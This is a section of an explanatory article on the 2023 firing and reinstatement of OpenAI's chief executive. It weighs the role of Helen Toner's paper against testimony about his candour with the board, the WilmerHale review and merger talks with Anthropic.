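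## How much did the dispute matter to the firing and the reinstatement?

The quarrel over the paper probably contributed to Altman's firing, mainly because of what he allegedly told Ilya Sutskever about Tasha McCauley. Toner and McCauley both cite that episode as one of several reasons for firing him. Sutskever had wanted Altman removed long before the paper came out. The quarrel seems to have had little to do with Altman's return.

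### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November 2023, the four directors told Altman on a video call that they were firing him. They then announced publicly that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board, but gave no examples. Altman testified in 2026 that they had told him nothing more in private (Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, The Verge's live blog of the trial). The directors also removed Greg Brockman from the board, and he quit the company hours later.

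Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took over as interim chief executive. That Sunday, the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who followed him. By Monday, 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the whole board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and later testified that he changed sides because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed".

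The two sides reached a deal on 21 November, and Altman was back the next day. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chairman of a new board with the economist Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo, the only member of the old board to stay. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left, and Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first. In messages to staff, published in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman and Taylor promised an independent review of what had happened, and Altman thanked Toner and McCauley for their effort in reaching a solution.

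### Toner's account

Toner gave her fullest public explanation on the TED AI Show podcast on 28 May 2024. She said that for years Altman had made it hard for the board to do its job by withholding information, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and, in some cases, "outright lying to the board". She gave four examples.

The first was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which Toner said the directors learned about on Twitter. Altman replied in an interview the next day that OpenAI had not expected ChatGPT to take off as it did, and that he had talked a lot with the board about a release plan. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a sceptical essay that quotes his reply, accepts Toner's claim but doubts it matters much, since nobody has shown that Altman broke a rule about what to tell the board. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, gave Toner some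 support when she testified in 2026 that the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern about the lack of communication (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Zilis is the mother of several of Musk's children and appeared as his witness.

Toner's next example was the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. She said Altman owned it while presenting himself to the board as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. In her 2025 deposition, parts of which Heath published, she said the directors found out by accident, after people at a dinner asked D'Angelo how the fund worked and he emailed the board to ask. OpenAI said it put the fund in Altman's name because that was the quickest way to start it, and that the arrangement was always meant to be temporary. Altman testified that he never received any money from the fund. He said he held the position because he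 was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and anyone else would have faced a tax problem. Neither explanation covers why the directors weren't told.

Her third complaint was that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. She gave no details on the podcast, but McCauley gave some in her deposition. McCauley agreed with a lawyer that the reasons for the firing included Altman's claim that three enhancements to GPT-4 had all won approval from the company's safety board, and his failure to disclose a test of GPT-4 in India done without the safety board's review. She also agreed that he had misrepresented the legal department as saying that a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need safety review. On that last point, she said the directors had seen screenshots.

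Sutskever's testimony weakens the screenshots as evidence. He had compiled them for the directors, but he testified that they came from Murati and that he never checked with Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported. He also said he realised in hindsight that he did not know whether Altman had supported or opposed a safety review of the model.

Toner's last example was the aftermath of her paper, which she said the press had "way overplayed". She said that after the paper came out, Altman "started lying to other board members" to push her off the board, and that this "really damaged our ability to trust him". By her account, the episode strengthened a case the directors were considering before it happened. In late October 2023, when it took place, they were "already talking pretty seriously about whether we needed to fire him". Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI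 board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, gave the episode a larger role than she did, writing that things "ultimately came to a head" after the paper.

In December 2023, Toner had given a similar but much vaguer explanation. She declined to give the Wall Street Journal details but said the reason for the firing was a lack of trust, not AI safety, according to Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*. In video testimony shown to jurors in May 2026, she said the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause". She said the pattern concerned Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to oversight, as quoted by Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*.

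Toner ruled out AI safety as the reason for the firing and then complained about safety processes. These positions are consistent if the directors worried less about the danger of any particular product than about whether they could believe what Altman told them about it. Four of the six reasons McCauley confirmed concern safety reviews or the failure to appoint a safety specialist to the board, and three of those four are about what Altman said or did not say.

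Toner has kept to this account for more than two years, but it also favors her. Altman had just been trying to remove her from the board when she voted to fire him, and her vote looks less like retaliation if the directors were already discussing his dismissal before he tried. Evidence about the timing from someone else is therefore especially useful.

### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever said in his deposition that he had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year", and he said much the same at the trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He had been waiting for departures from the board, which came earlier in 2023, so he had both the wish and the opportunity to act before anyone at OpenAI had read "Decoding Intentions".

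In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever says he discussed his concerns about Altman with Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, and that one or all of them then asked him for supporting screenshots. He thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo. He wrote a 52-page memo and sent it to the three of them as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. The memo accused Altman of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever told Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, that the action he had thought appropriate was "termination."

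OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked him about several episodes in the memo, including conflicting things Altman had allegedly told Sutskever and another senior researcher about how the company would be run, Altman's alleged retaliation against Murati for criticizing him, and his earlier departure from the start-up investor Y Combinator. None of the episodes she raised involved Toner's paper.

The memo was better evidence of what Sutskever believed than of what Altman had done. Much of it came from Murati, and Sutskever had not checked her account with several of the people it named because, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He told Eddy that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also called the process leading to the firing "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

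Toner's testimony supports part of that criticism. The directors had not let Altman or Brockman give their side, and had not pulled their personnel files or consulted Microsoft, according to Field and Lopatto (2026), who covered the second day of her video testimony for The Verge. Murati, the main source for the memo, testified that the board had not followed "a process that could be trusted".

Sutskever's doubts about Altman were a year old, but that does not establish when the four directors began to discuss firing Altman together. The clearest evidence of that timing is still Toner's word. At some point after the paper appeared, Sutskever had also told Altman that he supported removing Toner. Whatever his reason for saying so, he was clearly not firing Altman out of loyalty to her or her paper, since he had largely agreed with Altman about the paper.

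### Did the paper set off the firing?

"Decoding Intentions" does not appear to have caused the firing, although the timing suggests a link. The paper came out in October, Altman tried to remove Toner from the board within days, and by mid-November she and three colleagues had fired him. But Sutskever's testimony shows that he had seriously considered dismissing Altman before the paper came out, and Toner says the same of the group.

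Altman's campaign against Toner may still have affected the timing. Brockman testified at the trial that he had supported removing her but gave no reason, according to WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’*. Her removal could have left the board without the votes to dismiss Altman, so the other directors had good reason to hurry. That would help explain why they prepared so badly, but it is an inference from their position, and Sutskever blamed the rush on inexperience.

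The evidence fits better with Toner's version, in which the attempt to remove her confirmed a distrust that already existed. McCauley's sworn answers support this, since she agreed that six incidents had led to the firing and the misrepresentation about Toner was one of them. Three others concerned safety reviews, and the remaining two were Altman's failure to tell the board about ChatGPT and his foot-dragging over a safety specialist, which she said had "exacerbated our concerns". She was answering a lawyer's list of questions, so her answers don't rank the incidents. The list also leaves out the startup fund, which Toner considered important. Field and Lopatto summarised the description of the firing heard in court as primarily about the fund, with "some drama about Toner's paper" besides.

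Even a minor reason could have been decisive, because the dismissal needed the votes of all four directors who backed it. Sutskever needed little persuading. Toner and McCauley both say the episode damaged their trust in Altman, but neither has said she would have voted to keep him had it not happened. D'Angelo's reasons are less well documented than theirs.

The paper's contents were very nearly incidental to the firing. If Altman had wanted Toner off the board for missing meetings, and had given Sutskever the same false account of McCauley's opinion, the directors would have had the same complaint about his honesty without any comparison of ChatGPT and Claude. The attempt to remove her is harder to dismiss, because two of the four directors have named it as a reason for their decision. Without it, the directors would still have had Sutskever's memo and the other incidents on McCauley's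 list, and they might well have fired Altman anyway, though perhaps not that week.

### How Altman and OpenAI answered

In his reply to the podcast, Altman addressed ChatGPT specifically but otherwise spoke in general terms, saying, "I respectfully, but very significantly disagree with her recollection of events." His disagreement presumably covers the accusation that he lied to other directors, but he did not say what he had told them about Toner or McCauley.

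Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, said in a statement to the podcast that he was disappointed Toner kept returning to these issues, and he pointed to the outside review of the firing. He and Summers also replied to an Economist article by Toner and McCauley, and said their first step had been to commission that review. Neither reply addressed the claim about the paper.

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to conduct the review they cited. Its lawyers held dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. In the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the firing to "a breakdown in trust" between the old board and Altman. It found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

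Both sides could find some support in WilmerHale's review. The firm concluded that the board's 17 November announcement accurately described the directors' reasons, which means they did think Altman had not been candid. Taylor told reporters that the review had also found the board "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). But the directors could have sincerely distrusted Altman even if he had done nothing wrong, and the summary contains no finding on whether he had misled them.

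OpenAI's summary also says the firing did not result from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. That list leaves out statements to the board, which Toner and McCauley were complaining about. The summary does not mention the paper, McCauley's denial or the attempt to remove Toner. Toner and McCauley described the general problem in a joint statement quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). They wrote that they had told the investigators that nobody should accept "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight".

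OpenAI never published a full report, so outsiders can't tell how WilmerHale assessed the McCauley episode. McCauley also had doubts about Taylor's independence. She testified that Altman had earlier proposed Taylor as a director and that, as she recalled, Taylor himself had raised his long acquaintance with Altman as a possible conflict. Sutskever told Eddy he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers.

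*An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview* took the new board's confidence in Altman as evidence in his favour, since at least five directors had presumably seen the findings and kept him. It called the evidence on the alleged lie equivocal and leaned slightly towards Altman. That was a reasonable reading in 2024, when Toner was the only named person making the accusation. McCauley has since backed it under oath, which makes the conclusion harder to defend. The new directors' confidence is also weak evidence, because they could have believed that Altman misled Sutskever and still decided that OpenAI was better off with him, particularly after almost all of its staff had threatened to leave.

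At the trial Altman answered the accusations of dishonesty more directly. He called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", said he felt bad about "the misunderstandings" with the board, and denied that he had tried to deceive the directors. In the testimony that reporters published, he again did not discuss this conversation, so his general denial covers the McCauley episode only by implication.

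The jury in Musk's lawsuit sided with OpenAI and Altman in May 2026, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Musk had accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the charitable mission he had helped to fund. He wanted damages, their removal from the company's leadership and a reversal of its conversion to a for-profit structure. The verdict did not settle whether the old board had been right to fire Altman or whether Altman had misreported McCauley's opinion. Jurors heard about both because they bore on Altman's honesty, but they could have believed Toner and McCauley completely and still found against Musk.

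### Altman's return and the talks with Anthropic

The paper came up again because of what the directors did after the firing. Sutskever testified that Toner told the other directors that weekend about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first contact. The directors then held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person from Anthropic, who were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles. The talks ended almost immediately. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal and recalled Toner as the most supportive of the directors.

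Critics connect the talks with the paper's praise for Anthropic. *Ilya Sutskever's OpenAI deposition* (2025), a post on a personal blog, calls the talks "stunning" and immediately follows this with "The Helen Toner Problem", a list that includes her links to Anthropic, the paper and Sutskever's reaction to it. Presented together, these facts suggest that Toner had favoured a competitor all along.

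OpenAI had just lost its chief executive and was in danger of losing most of its staff when the board considered a merger with Anthropic. Toner testified that a merger was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". As Sutskever recalled, none of the other directors, who had not written the paper, opposed it either. To show that the paper and the firing were part of a plan to hand OpenAI to Anthropic, critics would need evidence that the board and Anthropic had discussed a merger before 17 November. Sutskever said he had heard speculation about Anthropic contacting directors that month, but nothing definitive.

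One of Toner's remarks probably did her more harm that weekend than the paper did. OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be contrary to its mission. Toner answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that at that point his answer was "definitely" no.

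Altman returned because employees, investors and Microsoft wanted him back and the directors could not hold the company together without him. The staff letter called for every director to resign, not only Toner. Altman's own conditions for returning, which Molo pressed him about at the trial, included the departure of the original board, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*. Altman's anger about the paper may have made him keener to see Toner go, but McCauley, who had no part in writing it, lost her seat in the same deal.
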